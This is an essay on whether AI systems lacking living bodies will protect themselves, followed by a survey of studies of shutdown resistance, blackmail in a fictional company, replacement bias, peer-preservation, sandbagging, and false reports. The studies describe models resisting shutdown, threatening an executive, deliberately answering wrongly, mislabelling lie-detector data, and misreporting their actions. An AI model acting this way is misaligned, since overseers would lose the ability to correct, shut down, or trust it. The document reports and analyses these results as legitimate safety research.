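Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, begins with the fact that thinking uses energy. The argument is short:

1. Information processing in any actual system depends on energy.
2. The system's use of energy depends on what the system is made of.
3. So its information processing depends on what it is made of, and substrate independence is false.

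"Depends on" here means that changes in one thing cause important changes in the other. Thagard admits the argument isn't strictly deductive and concludes only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases.

The biological evidence is that brains use a lot of energy. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses around 20% of its energy, so an animal that evolves more neurons has to find more food. Thagard agrees with researchers who think our ancestors' brains could grow so much about 1.5 million years ago because cooking made food easier to digest.

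Different hardware needs very different amounts of power. A brain runs on about 20 watts. According to an estimate that Thagard cites, an artificial neural network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, or 25 million times as much. Neuromorphic chips, designed to work more like neurons, are far more efficient. IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion of them, as many as a brain has, would use about 6,000 watts, although they are much simpler than real neurons.

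These figures show that material affects which intelligent systems people can afford to build and how fast they will run, but not that the same program would reach different conclusions on a less efficient chip. Thagard accepts that artificial intelligence may be possible, perhaps through engineering that ignores how human minds work, but mainly doubts that computers could have emotions and conscious experience, seeing both as closely tied to the body.

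The argument does suggest one difference in motives. An animal has to spend much of its time looking for food or it will starve. A computer's owners pay for its electricity and get rid of it if it uses too much. But this difference comes from who supplies the energy rather than what the system is made of. A hospital patient on a feeding tube doesn't need to look for food, while a robot working alone on Mars would have to keep its own batteries charged.

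### How much detail belongs to the role

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, but they disagree about how detailed the description of that role should be. We could describe hunger as a state that arises when energy runs low and leads to a search for more. By that description, a robot vacuum cleaner heading for its charger is hungry. We could add that hunger spoils concentration, worsens moods and makes food taste better, which would exclude the vacuum cleaner but perhaps not a sophisticated robot. If we also included the hormones involved and the timing of each nerve signal, only animals much like us could be hungry.

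Functionalists agree that having a mind depends on filling a functional role. Coarse-grained functionalists think a fairly general description of that role is enough, usually one that a computer program could satisfy, while fine-grained functionalists think the role includes much more of what living cells do. A fine-grained functionalist can therefore reject the idea of a silicon mind without claiming that carbon has any special power.

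In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that very few physical systems could fill a role as complicated as the brain's. Natural selection did not favor keeping the brain's information processing separate from its metabolism, and the two became entangled. One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes. An artificial replacement for a neuron would have to respond to it in a huge number of places. Other researchers have found that some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of metabolism. A chip produces no such by-products, so it would have to imitate this firing without needing the protection.

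Simulating all this on a computer may not be practical. Cao points out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation.

Cao makes an argument about the brain's functional organization and takes no position on consciousness. The argument applies only to whole minds operating in ordinary life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about whether other materials could support narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer details matter there. A chess program can give its move as speech or display it on a screen. Cao thinks this shows only that the output can take different forms, because we know how to translate it, and that the process behind the output may still depend on its material.

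These arguments have merit as claims about minds, but the output is often what matters in predicting what an AI system will do. If an agent issues a command that copies its files to another server, the files will arrive whether or not anything like a human thought produced the command.

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) objects that Chalmers's neuron-replacement argument assumes each artificial part does the same thing as the neuron it replaces, when doing the same thing is a matter of degree. A signal that takes a millisecond longer is a small change, and many small changes could add up as more neurons are replaced. We therefore can't conclude that the person's experience stays the same on the grounds that everything else does.

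Chalmers has answered that brains are noisy, so a replacement for a neuron only needs to behave in ways the neuron might have. If a neuron takes between 10 and 12 milliseconds to respond, a chip that takes 11 is as good as the original. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change as they work, so they may not respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. A chip that matches a neuron at one time may not change as the neuron would have over the following year.

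This reply weakens an argument for substrate independence, but Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that it doesn't show that biological details matter. Some of them may make no difference to anything we care about. *Is the mind a program?*, a LessWrong post, describes a condition that could help decide this. It says that a simulation that includes only the firing of neurons must be able to predict later firing from earlier firing alone. If it can't, it has left out something that affects the brain's behaviour.

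Some motives may depend on more of the brain's physical detail than others. If you want to visit your sister next week, you will probably still want to after a night's sleep, two cups of coffee and a slight fever, even though each of these changes what your neurons are doing. This suggests that some motives don't depend on the finest details of neural activity. Cao could answer that these changes all happen within a living human brain, so they don't show that a chip could have the same wish.

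A coarse description of hunger, like the loose description "protects itself", fits many machines but lets us predict little about them. A vacuum cleaner can fit the description without getting irritable when its battery is low, as people do when they are hungry. A detailed description would let us predict much more, but only about creatures whose bodies we already know to be like ours.

### Nervous systems and living bodies

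Godfrey-Smith also gives a positive reason to think that biology matters to consciousness. Besides the signals that pass between connected neurons, nervous systems produce slower electrical rhythms across large areas, which doctors can record as brain waves. In one experiment, researchers showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. The flies usually attended to the larger object, and their brain activity tended to match its flicker. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, the flies attended to it more often, and some of their brain rhythms synchronized with its flicker.

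Godfrey-Smith takes this as part of the evidence that such rhythms contribute to experience, and concludes that conscious AI would need new hardware. The hardware might not have to be alive, but it would need large-scale patterns of activity like those in brains. A program that only described these patterns wouldn't be enough.

This experiment is more relevant to motivation than most of the evidence about consciousness, because the reward changed what the flies were interested in. But it doesn't show that only a brain rhythm can produce such a change. Engineers can reward a camera system for following small objects, and it will begin to follow them, even if consciousness requires the rhythm and the system therefore isn't conscious.

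In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth uses "biological naturalism" to mean the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. The argument begins with the body's need to regulate itself. When you stand up, for example, your blood pressure briefly rises so that you don't faint. Seth thinks the brain regulates the body by predicting its state and acting to make the prediction come true. The predictions serve as targets, like the setting on a thermostat. On this theory, emotions are how we experience the regulation, which is why they feel good or bad.

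Even single cells have this need to stay alive. They continually make and repair themselves, a process biologists call autopoiesis. Seth argues that we therefore can't split a living creature into a mind that wants things and a body that runs it, the way we can split a computer into software and hardware.

If having any desires required a living body to maintain, present AI systems would have none. Seth draws a different conclusion because he distinguishes consciousness, which is what it is like to be something, from intelligence, which is what it can do. Nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a storm, but a computer that simulates playing chess does play a version of chess. Seth therefore allows that a good enough simulation of an intelligent process may count as intelligence, although he thinks some biological forms of intelligence might be impossible to simulate well.

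Self-preservation can fall on either side of this distinction. A simulated fear of death may be no more real than the simulated rain. But suppose a program controls its own off switch and, while imitating a character who disables one, sends the command that disables its own. The program will then be harder to turn off, whether or not it was afraid.

Seth also contrasts organisms, whose goals usually come from within, with AI agents, whose goals come from people. He suggests that machines may have only a weaker kind of agency. That difference could matter a great deal for deciding what we owe them. It matters less for predicting behaviour, since a guard dog whose owner taught it to attack intruders may bite as hard as a wolf. The origin of a goal affects how easily it might change, but we can study that without deciding whether the system is alive.

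Seth says that robots, even if they aren't alive, might have to manage their energy and the condition of their bodies. This would be a real form of self-regulation, although they wouldn't continually produce themselves as cells do. He also warns that conscious AI might have interests of its own beyond those its designers gave it. This doesn't imply that an unconscious system would always do what its designers wanted. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he worries that people who gave AI systems rights might be unable to turn them off even when the systems acted against human interests.

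Late in life, the philosopher Daniel Dennett came to think that neurons have to compete for energy, and that this competition might be essential to intelligence. In a computer, every transistor gets power regardless of how useful it has been. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objects that programs can simulate competition, as genetic algorithms have done for decades by keeping the most successful of many candidate solutions and varying them. He also doubts that an idle neuron really goes without energy.

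### The wrong temperature

Demski has described an argument by his collaborator Sahil that does lead to a prediction about motives. In the thought experiment, you are in bed, adjusting the blankets and the window to stay comfortable. Without your knowledge, an alien scans you and your surroundings molecule by molecule and runs a perfect simulation of them on a computer. The copy of you keeps adjusting its simulated blankets, but its existence now depends on the temperature of the alien's computer, which could overheat and stop. The copy does nothing about that, because all its thoughts about temperature are about the simulated bedroom.

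Sahil argues that copying a mind into a new material can break the connection between what it cares about and what keeps it going, even if the copy reasons as well as the original. Similarly, he expects language models to be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves very wilfully, because they will learn to care about something other than the physical system that runs them.

Demski replies that someone can tell the copy it is in a simulation. It could then distinguish the temperature of its simulated bedroom from that of the computer and try to control both. Even if nobody told it, it might work out the truth from evidence, unless the deception was perfect.

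According to Sahil, a copy that is told what it runs on no longer matches the original person, who never heard this, but a copy that isn't told can't look after the machine it depends on. Demski accepts that this is a flaw in some arguments that a perfect simulation would preserve everything about a person. But an AI system doesn't need to be a perfect simulation of anyone, so its developers can tell it what it runs on.

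Something similar happens with dangers that people can't sense. Carbon monoxide has no smell, and we did not evolve a fear of it. People still install carbon monoxide alarms. Learning that the gas can kill them was enough, because they already wanted to live.

The analogy between the copy and a language model also fails here, because the copy has inherited your wish to live. Once it learns about the computer, that wish gives it a reason to protect it. A language model may already have the information, since its training text describes language models and the servers they run on. But that knowledge won't lead it to protect the server unless it also has a goal that depends on the server, or a trained tendency to stay on. Demski's reply therefore removes an obstacle to self-defence but doesn't show that a model would have a motive for it.

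Sahil himself stresses the gap between knowing and caring. People know they are made of atoms but don't mind when their bodies replace some of them. A machine might likewise understand its hardware and remain indifferent to it. This is possible, but people's indifference makes sense because nothing they want depends on keeping the same atoms. They would care about a particular atom if their lives depended on it. An intelligent system can care about many more things as means than it cares about for their own sake.

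Commenters on Demski's account raised two other objections. One commenter argued that the copy still has a survival drive inside the simulation. If the simulated room became cold enough, the simulated body would die, so simulated temperature affects the copy's survival just as real temperature affected yours. On this view, the copy lacks only knowledge of a fact about its situation.

Another commenter gave a stranger counterexample. Some people who think they may already be living in a simulation reason about who could be running it, and try to be interesting or helpful so that it will continue. If they are in a simulation, they are trying to protect themselves by thinking about what lies outside it. Their efforts might not work, but the example shows that a mind can think about things beyond the world it was built to deal with.

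A close connection with the material isn't enough for a system to protect itself. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure chips, and according to Seth, some of them worked only at certain room temperatures. These chips depended on temperature much more closely than an ordinary computer does, but that gave them no way to adjust the heating. An ordinary program that manages the cooling in a data centre could use a temperature sensor and control of the fans to keep the machine it runs on from overheating, and its code could be the same on another kind of chip.

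### What would count against the prediction?

Sahil claims only that self-defence will be difficult for AI systems, so a single case of it wouldn't refute him. One commenter asked what evidence would. Users of OpenAI's GPT-4o had campaigned to keep the model available, but Sahil could say that the people were doing the important work. The commenter worried that defenders of the argument would keep saying this as long as any people were involved.

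Demski similarly worries that the test would come too late for us to learn anything useful from it, because an AI system that didn't depend on people at all would have to replace the whole world economy. The standard is also stricter than the one we apply to ourselves. A person who calls an ambulance depends on the telephone company, the driver and the hospital, but we still say the person acted to stay alive.

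Demski reports that Sahil's view implies many empirical predictions, which he and Sahil planned to list. Demski thinks one might concern performance on Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. But poor results there could have many other causes, such as bad planning.

A more direct test would compare two threats to the same task. Suppose an agent has to finish a long calculation that depends on two servers, one that runs the agent and one that stores its data. In some trials, the agent sees a log showing that the cooling on its own server is failing, and in others it sees the same log for the data server. The agent has the tools to fix either problem, and the calculation will fail if it doesn't. If Sahil is right, agents should be worse at protecting their own server. If they protect both equally well, the supposed difficulty in caring for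 their own hardware has made no difference in this setting.

The comparison matters because an agent that ignored both logs might not care about finishing the calculation. An agent that protected both servers would not have shown that it values survival for its own sake, since the task gives it a reason to protect each one. But Sahil's prediction is about whether AI systems can defend themselves effectively, so the test would still be relevant to it.

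### Feeling a need and acting on it

Felt drives and behavioural dispositions are often treated as one thing in arguments about living bodies. A felt drive is an experience that pushes us to act, such as hunger or fear. A behavioural disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. In animals the two usually occur together, but they can occur separately.

| | Acts to meet the need | Doesn't act to meet it |
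|---|---|---|
| Feels the need | A hungry person making lunch | A person on hunger strike |
| Presumably doesn't feel it | A robot vacuum cleaner returning to its charger | A torch with a dying battery |

People can also act on needs they don't feel. Someone with high blood pressure may feel well and still take pills for it every morning. Fear of a stroke may motivate them, but they don't feel the high blood pressure itself.

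A robot vacuum cleaner will cross the room to recharge its battery, but it won't try to stop anyone from switching it off. Engineers could program an equally unfeeling machine to drive away from anyone who reached for its switch, so the vacuum cleaner's lack of feeling doesn't explain why it doesn't resist.

Feelings seem to make a large difference to how well people protect themselves. Sahil emphasizes a condition in which people can detect pain but don't mind it. According to Demski, many people with it die before adulthood. Knowing that burns are harmful is apparently a poor substitute for wanting to pull your hand away. An AI system without anything like pain might similarly neglect slow damage to its hardware, even if it could describe the damage accurately.

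Demski suggests that reinforcement learning could serve some of the functions of pain, because it can punish a robot for grinding its gears. One objection is that the robot might learn to interfere with the punishment signal instead of protecting its gears. Demski answers that animals can have the same problem. People take painkillers and keep using an injured knee, for instance, so having a living body doesn't guarantee that someone will look after it.

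Shutdown also differs from wear and tear. A body faces small dangers all day, and many require a response within a fraction of a second. People usually shut down an AI system by a definite act. A message or a scheduled command may come first, and a system that can read and plan could notice it without any sensation. Such a system may therefore be able to resist a shutdown even if it is bad at looking after its hardware.

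### If machines aren't alive, will they let people switch them off?

With this distinction, we can test the argument that AI systems will not protect themselves:

1. Animals act to stay alive because they have metabolisms to maintain and feel pain, hunger and fear.
2. AI systems have no metabolism and feel nothing.
3. So AI systems will not act to stay running.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. People stay warm by burning food, but a boiler and a thermostat can keep a house at 20 degrees even though the house has no metabolism and never feels cold. The argument also needs the premise that nothing except metabolism or feeling can make a system act to stay running.

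The premise that a system needs feelings to resist shutdown is implausible. A system without feelings could still have a goal that it can't achieve once it is off, or rewards in training could have favoured staying on, or it could have learned to act like the people and fictional robots in its training text. Someone who expects AI systems to accept shutdown because they aren't alive has to explain why none of these would produce resistance. Someone who expects clever machines to resist shutdown because clever animals resist death likewise has to explain what would produce that resistance in a machine.

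The lack of a metabolism can still lower the probability of self-preservation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose bodily drives would make a creature protect itself with a probability of 0.9, instrumental reasoning with a probability of 0.2, and imitation of human text also with a probability of 0.2. If these are independent, the probability that at least one of them works is

1 − (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.936

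For a machine without bodily drives, we remove the first factor:

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36

The difference is large, so biology is relevant. But 0.36 is far from zero, and it depends entirely on the machine's goals and training. The probability might be much higher for a system with a long-term goal that only it could achieve, and much lower for one whose training had reliably taught it to accept shutdown.

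A defender of the negative argument could insist that behaviour without feeling isn't *self*-preservation, because there is no self for which survival matters. We could accept this and call the behaviour "shutdown resistance" instead, but operators who can't turn the system off would have the same problem. The distinction would matter more if they were deciding whether turning the system off would harm it.

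Someone could also argue that self-protective behaviour itself requires feelings, perhaps because a system without them could not respond flexibly enough to a new threat. That would be a prediction about what silicon systems can do. To make it testable, they would need to specify a kind of self-protective behaviour that depends on feeling. A system that nobody thought was conscious could then disprove the prediction by behaving that way.

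Future hardware could make the material matter more, though its effect may be the opposite of what sceptics expect. Seth discusses what Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, in which a program can't be separated from the particular hardware that runs it. Today's language models are easy to copy, so destroying one server need not destroy the model. A system using mortal computation would have no exact backup. If it had a goal that only it could pursue, it would have more reason than a language model to protect its hardware, and in that respect would be more like an animal.

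## What tests of AI systems show about self-preservation and deception

Researchers test language models by putting them in simulated situations where someone is about to shut them down, replace them or restrict what they can do. Many models sometimes resist, and some mislead people while doing so. Silicon systems can therefore behave in a self-preserving way, but this behavior has at least four possible explanations. Researchers try to tell these apart by changing one feature of a situation and checking whether the models resist less often.

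| Explanation | Resistance should become rarer when |
|---|---|
| The model is pursuing its assigned task | The task is finished, or someone else will finish it |
| The model prefers to go on existing | The model has less to lose |
| The model is imitating human text | The situation looks less like a story about someone under threat |
| The instructions confuse the model | The instructions make clear what comes first |

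Imitation is the hardest of these explanations to test, because a model that copied a wish to survive from human writing would behave much like one that acquired the wish in some other way.

### Shutdown during a maths test

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran the best-known shutdown experiment. A model had to solve a series of maths problems and, partway through, was told that requesting the next one would shut it down. In an early version, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs when it was instructed to allow the shutdown.

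A later version covered thirteen models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable ones, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instructions put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions could explain these results. The user had asked the model to finish the problems but also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. In their version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs when told only to allow a shutdown. When the researchers also stated that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, it did so in all 1,000 runs. It complied just as reliably when they added that they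 would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

In another version, the shutdown request came only after the model had handed in its answers. All three models complied every time. This is evidence against a strong wish to survive, which should not disappear when the maths is done. The models could still have a weak wish that instructions can override. However, Palisade found that some models resisted shutdown more after learning that they would never run again.

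The experiment suggests that the models were confused about which instruction to follow, and that they so often chose the maths because they were pursuing the task. The Palisade researchers agree that a drive to finish the task largely explains what the models did. The behaviour is still a form of instrumental self-preservation, though a weak one if a sentence in the instructions can prevent it.

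### Stopping in the middle of programming work

A maths test with a sudden shutdown warning is an odd situation, and models may behave differently during ordinary work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of programming sessions and observed how seven models responded. Two sets of sessions came from standard tests of programming agents, and a third from real developers' work. The models could check whether an authorized operator had sent the request.

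Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. The highest single rate was 11.7%, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Being able to check the request made a large difference. In a smaller experiment without that ability, Qwen's rate of apparent resistance on Terminal-Bench was 47.5%, and Fable 5's was 23.0%, compared with zero when it could check. Some of this resistance was probably sensible caution, since an agent that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid unauthorized requests in files that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, Fable 5 for one, and Qwen for none.

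Doubts about authority can't explain every case. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. These made up a little under 1% of all responses there. Models often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 responded to a warning about its computing budget by writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

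Non-compliance was lowest in all three sets when the request said that the team had cancelled the task. We would expect this if the models were trying to finish their work, because cancellation leaves them nothing to finish. Biyani and colleagues do not list a wish to go on existing among the main reasons for non-compliance. However, the models gave no reason in about half of the SWE-bench cases, and the reasons they did give may not be the real ones. The tests also measure only what happens after a request arrives, so they would miss an agent that manipulated people into never asking it to stop.

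### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the maths and programming tests, shutdown usually interrupted the model's work as well as threatening the model. Anthropic's agentic misalignment study (2025) partly separated these two effects. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, the researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to the emails of a fictional company. Each model had an ordinary business task and learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their goals.

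In one version, the models had no specific goal, and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities as the current system. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. This is stronger evidence of a preference for continuing to exist than the maths test provides, because the models had no task to protect. Some of them wrote that self-preservation was critical, but others doubted that the replacement really had the same priorities, or reasoned that losing the current system would be bad for the company. Anthropic suspected that a combination of these factors was responsible. Imitation is also a serious possibility, given the heavy-handed plot that the Human Progress essay criticized.

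A follow-up by Anthropic in May 2026 supports a large role for training. Training Claude on examples of safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. The same report described other problems in high-risk simulations, including secret tampering with code, so success on this test doesn't show that a model is safe in other situations.

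### Swapping the model's role

If a company asks its AI system whether to replace it with one that scores slightly better, saying no might be reasonable, because changing systems takes time and money. To separate this caution from self-preservation, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked each model twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times.

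Whether an improvement is large enough to justify a change should not depend on which system is answering. The researchers therefore counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when it played that system, but replacing it when it played the replacement. They tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios. Most models switched like this in more than 40% of scenarios, and the rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast.

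A model that answered at random would reverse its recommendation to favour itself in both roles 25% of the time, and to favour the other system in both roles equally often. Most models almost never favoured the other system in both roles. In one analysis, Grok 4 Fast favoured itself in both roles in 77.0% of the scenarios and favoured the other system in both roles in none.

The researchers also asked models to compare the systems as outside judges. The judges' answers usually matched those given by models playing the proposed replacement, but models with high rates often disagreed with the judges when playing the current system. So the inconsistency came mainly from a bias against being replaced. The models justified keeping the current system by citing drawbacks that the scenario hadn't mentioned, such as the difficulty of integrating a new one. In a version where the current system was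 more likely to produce dangerous code, the six models tested still favoured themselves in 31% to 78% of scenarios.

Task pursuit doesn't explain this very well, because the new system would do the same work slightly better. Migliarini and colleagues interpret the results as a self-preservation bias, but role-play is another possible explanation. A model that learns it is "the current system" may argue for that side because it seems to be part of the role, without wanting to avoid replacement. No real system was facing replacement, and the model switched sides as soon as its role changed.

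Small changes to the description had large effects on one model, Qwen3-30B. Its rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% when the researchers called the replacement a fine-tuned version of the current system, and to 32.1% when they told the model to accept replacement. The same instruction lowered the rate from 33.2% to 3.2% in a version of the model that reasons at length before answering. Either imitation or a weak preference for survival that competes with instructions could produce this sensitivity.

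A model can have a low rate and still show poor judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended the other system in both roles in 23.7% of scenarios. In a separate test that used real models' published scores, it often agreed to be replaced by models with worse results.

### Breaking rules to get work done

Another way to look for a survival motive is to give agents ordinary work and see which pressures lead them to break rules. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and an improper shortcut. The shortcut involved interfering with a shutdown in some tasks, and taking money or using someone else's account in others. Each task had eight versions, and each model did every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all.

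The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Adding a threat to the agent's existence lowered the rate by half a percentage point, although a survival motive would be expected to raise it. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it no longer helped with the task.

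These results favour the explanation that the models were pursuing their tasks. In one task, a team was still 500 credits short after the agent had tried the official ways of saving money. GLM-5.1, a model from Z.ai, took the credits from another team without approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished. Both models faced the same obstacle, so the difference seems to be the priority each gave to finishing the task compared with following the rules.

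### Protecting other models

Some models break rules to protect another AI system. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models in situations where doing the assigned work honestly would lead to another model's shutdown or deletion. In one, the model had to grade the other model's work, and a low grade would get the other model shut down. Nobody asked the tested models to protect the other model. They learned only that they had worked with it before and how cooperative it had been.

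All eight models sometimes acted to protect the other model. They did so more often when it had been cooperative, with rates of up to 99% for some behaviours. They also protected themselves more when another model was involved. According to *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash interfered with its own shutdown in 2.3% of runs when alone and in nearly all runs with a partner. It wrote in its reasoning that its shutdown would deprive the partner of a collaborator. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the work because it considered the other model's shutdown unethical.

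The size of these effects is uncertain. A replication with five of the models found the same pattern, but Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. The original researchers also got different results when they ran that model again, possibly because Google had changed it in the meantime.

Neither pursuit of the assigned task nor self-interest explains this behavior well, because the models did their tasks badly to protect another AI system. Fortune (2026) reports two of the researchers' possible explanations, that the models learned from human data to protect others or that they have a general aversion to harming other agents. The replication is consistent with both, since its models protected a human employee who might lose their job about as often as they protected another AI system.

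### The agent's fate and the agent's task

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate an agent's concern for its task from its concern for itself. The researchers wrote 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown, handing over its work or reporting its own mistake. They tested 15 models from six developers in 6,944 conversations and checked what the agents did as well as what they said.

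The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of the conversations. This includes agents that protested and then complied, but 70% of the self-preservation cases ended without the outcome the person needed. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Requests to give up access or computing power met the most resistance, at 69%, while requests to accept shutdown ranked near the middle.

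The researchers then changed twelve of the scenarios one feature at a time. The table shows the proportion of all conversations in which an agent resisted and gave each kind of reason.

| Scenario | Agent cited its own fate | Agent cited the task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent faces permanent deletion, and the work will probably fail without it | 10% | 12% |
| The agent faces restrictions instead of deletion | 3% | 12% |
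| The work will get done without the agent | 10% | 6% |

Reducing the threat to the agent affected only the cases where it talked about itself, while providing another way to get the work done affected only those where it talked about the task. Both changes are hard to explain by a single motive. The effect of a backup also fits the earlier example of the agent translating an archive.

In other scenarios, the agent had to make the same decision but the consequences fell on someone or something else.

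| The agent's decision | When it affects the agent | In the comparison case |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to label data honestly for training a lie detector | 21% mislabelled data when the detector would monitor the agent | 7% when it would monitor another agent or a person |
| Whether to answer a knowledge test honestly | 24% gave wrong answers on purpose when a high score meant deletion | 5% when the score had no consequences |
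| Whether to mark a service for removal to save money | 51% protected the agent | 64% protected an ordinary tool |

The first two comparisons are good evidence that some models act differently because their own future is at stake, since confusing instructions would probably affect both versions about equally. The difference could come from a wish to survive, from imitation of fictional AIs, or from a belief that the agent will be useful later. In the cost-cutting scenario, by contrast, agents protected a tool at least as often as themselves, so someone who saw only the case involving the agent might have mistaken a general reluctance to remove things for self-preservation.

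The reasons also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 most often said that other people would suffer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 most often mentioned their own fate. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) connects risky behaviour under threat with a self-preservation trait in the model, by analogy with human personality. If models have such a trait, its similarity to a human one may be a sign that they learned it from human text.

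### Broken promises and false reports

Some of the earliest evidence of deception by agents comes from Apollo Research's tests of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In one test, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, the researchers gave o1 a goal that conflicted with what the user wanted. In 19% of runs, o1 appeared to do the user's task normally but secretly changed the results to serve the goal it had been given. When the researchers later asked about this, o1 denied it or gave another explanation in 99% of cases. The researchers had strongly emphasized the goal, and such behaviour was much rarer when they didn't. The tests therefore show that o1 could deceive people to achieve a goal, but not that it often would.

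The agents in the *SurvAIval* study also misled people. Among the 1,831 conversations that showed self-preservation, the agent's words matched its actions in 43%. In another 35%, it said it would take the necessary step but never did. In 9%, it falsely claimed to have taken the step. In the other 13%, it did what the person expected but changed the content, for example by leaving important facts out of a report.

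Self-preservation did not always involve deception in the models tested. Some agents left promises unkept because they ended the conversation too early, so an unkept promise isn't necessarily a lie. The judges used a stricter test for covert behaviour, counting a false statement only if the agent had already received the correct information. By this standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro was covert in 55% of its self-preservation cases. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were never covert and usually objected openly.

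Agents may also conceal why they resist. Zhang and colleagues could read the written reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In 35 of the model's 79 self-preservation cases, the reasoning was mainly about the model's survival, but the model told the person so in only 17 of those 35. Asking a model why it resisted is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether it wants to survive.

### When models recognize a test

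Models sometimes write that a situation must be a test. Tests could therefore underestimate how often models deceive or resist, if models behave well because they think someone is watching, or overestimate it, if they treat the situation as a game or a story in which resistance does no harm.

Anthropic's blackmail study is evidence for the first possibility. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. The maths test is evidence for the second. When Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply, its reasoning often included the possibility that the real puzzle was to get past the shutdown. This happened in 89% of the noncompliant cases where it had been given the simple instruction to allow a shutdown.

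Other results suggest that recognizing a test sometimes makes little difference to a model's behavior. In the *SurvAIval* study, 95% of Kimi K3's recorded reasoning and 98% of Qwen3.8-27B's described the situation as a probable test, but the models still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of those conversations, respectively. When researchers told agents that they were in an evaluation, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%.

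In the role-swapping experiment, the researchers intervened more directly by altering two models' activations to suppress signs that the models recognized a test. If the models had been hiding a stronger bias, it should have appeared, but one model's rate stayed at about 56% and the other's fell from 33% to 22%. This is some evidence that the models weren't hiding one, but the second model's results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers couldn't try the method on closed models such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

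Tests can also be more realistic. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear statements of test awareness in 1,680 runs, although a model's output might not reveal such awareness. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models rate how likely each programming session was to be a test. Sessions from standard tests scored at least 0.95 on average after the shutdown request. Sessions from real developers scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the judges gave genuine records of AI use. The tested models' non-compliance rate in the developers' sessions was 1.4%, so at least some resistance occurs in situations that don't look especially artificial.

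### Similar machines, different behaviour

Today's language models all run on conventional digital chips, so comparing them is useful. The table gives results from the role-swapping experiment for five models that scored about the same on a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Science questions answered correctly | Reversed its recommendation to favour itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 3.5% |
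| GPT-5.1 Chat | 85.6% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 82.8% | 46.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast (non-reasoning) | 85.7% | 77.7% |

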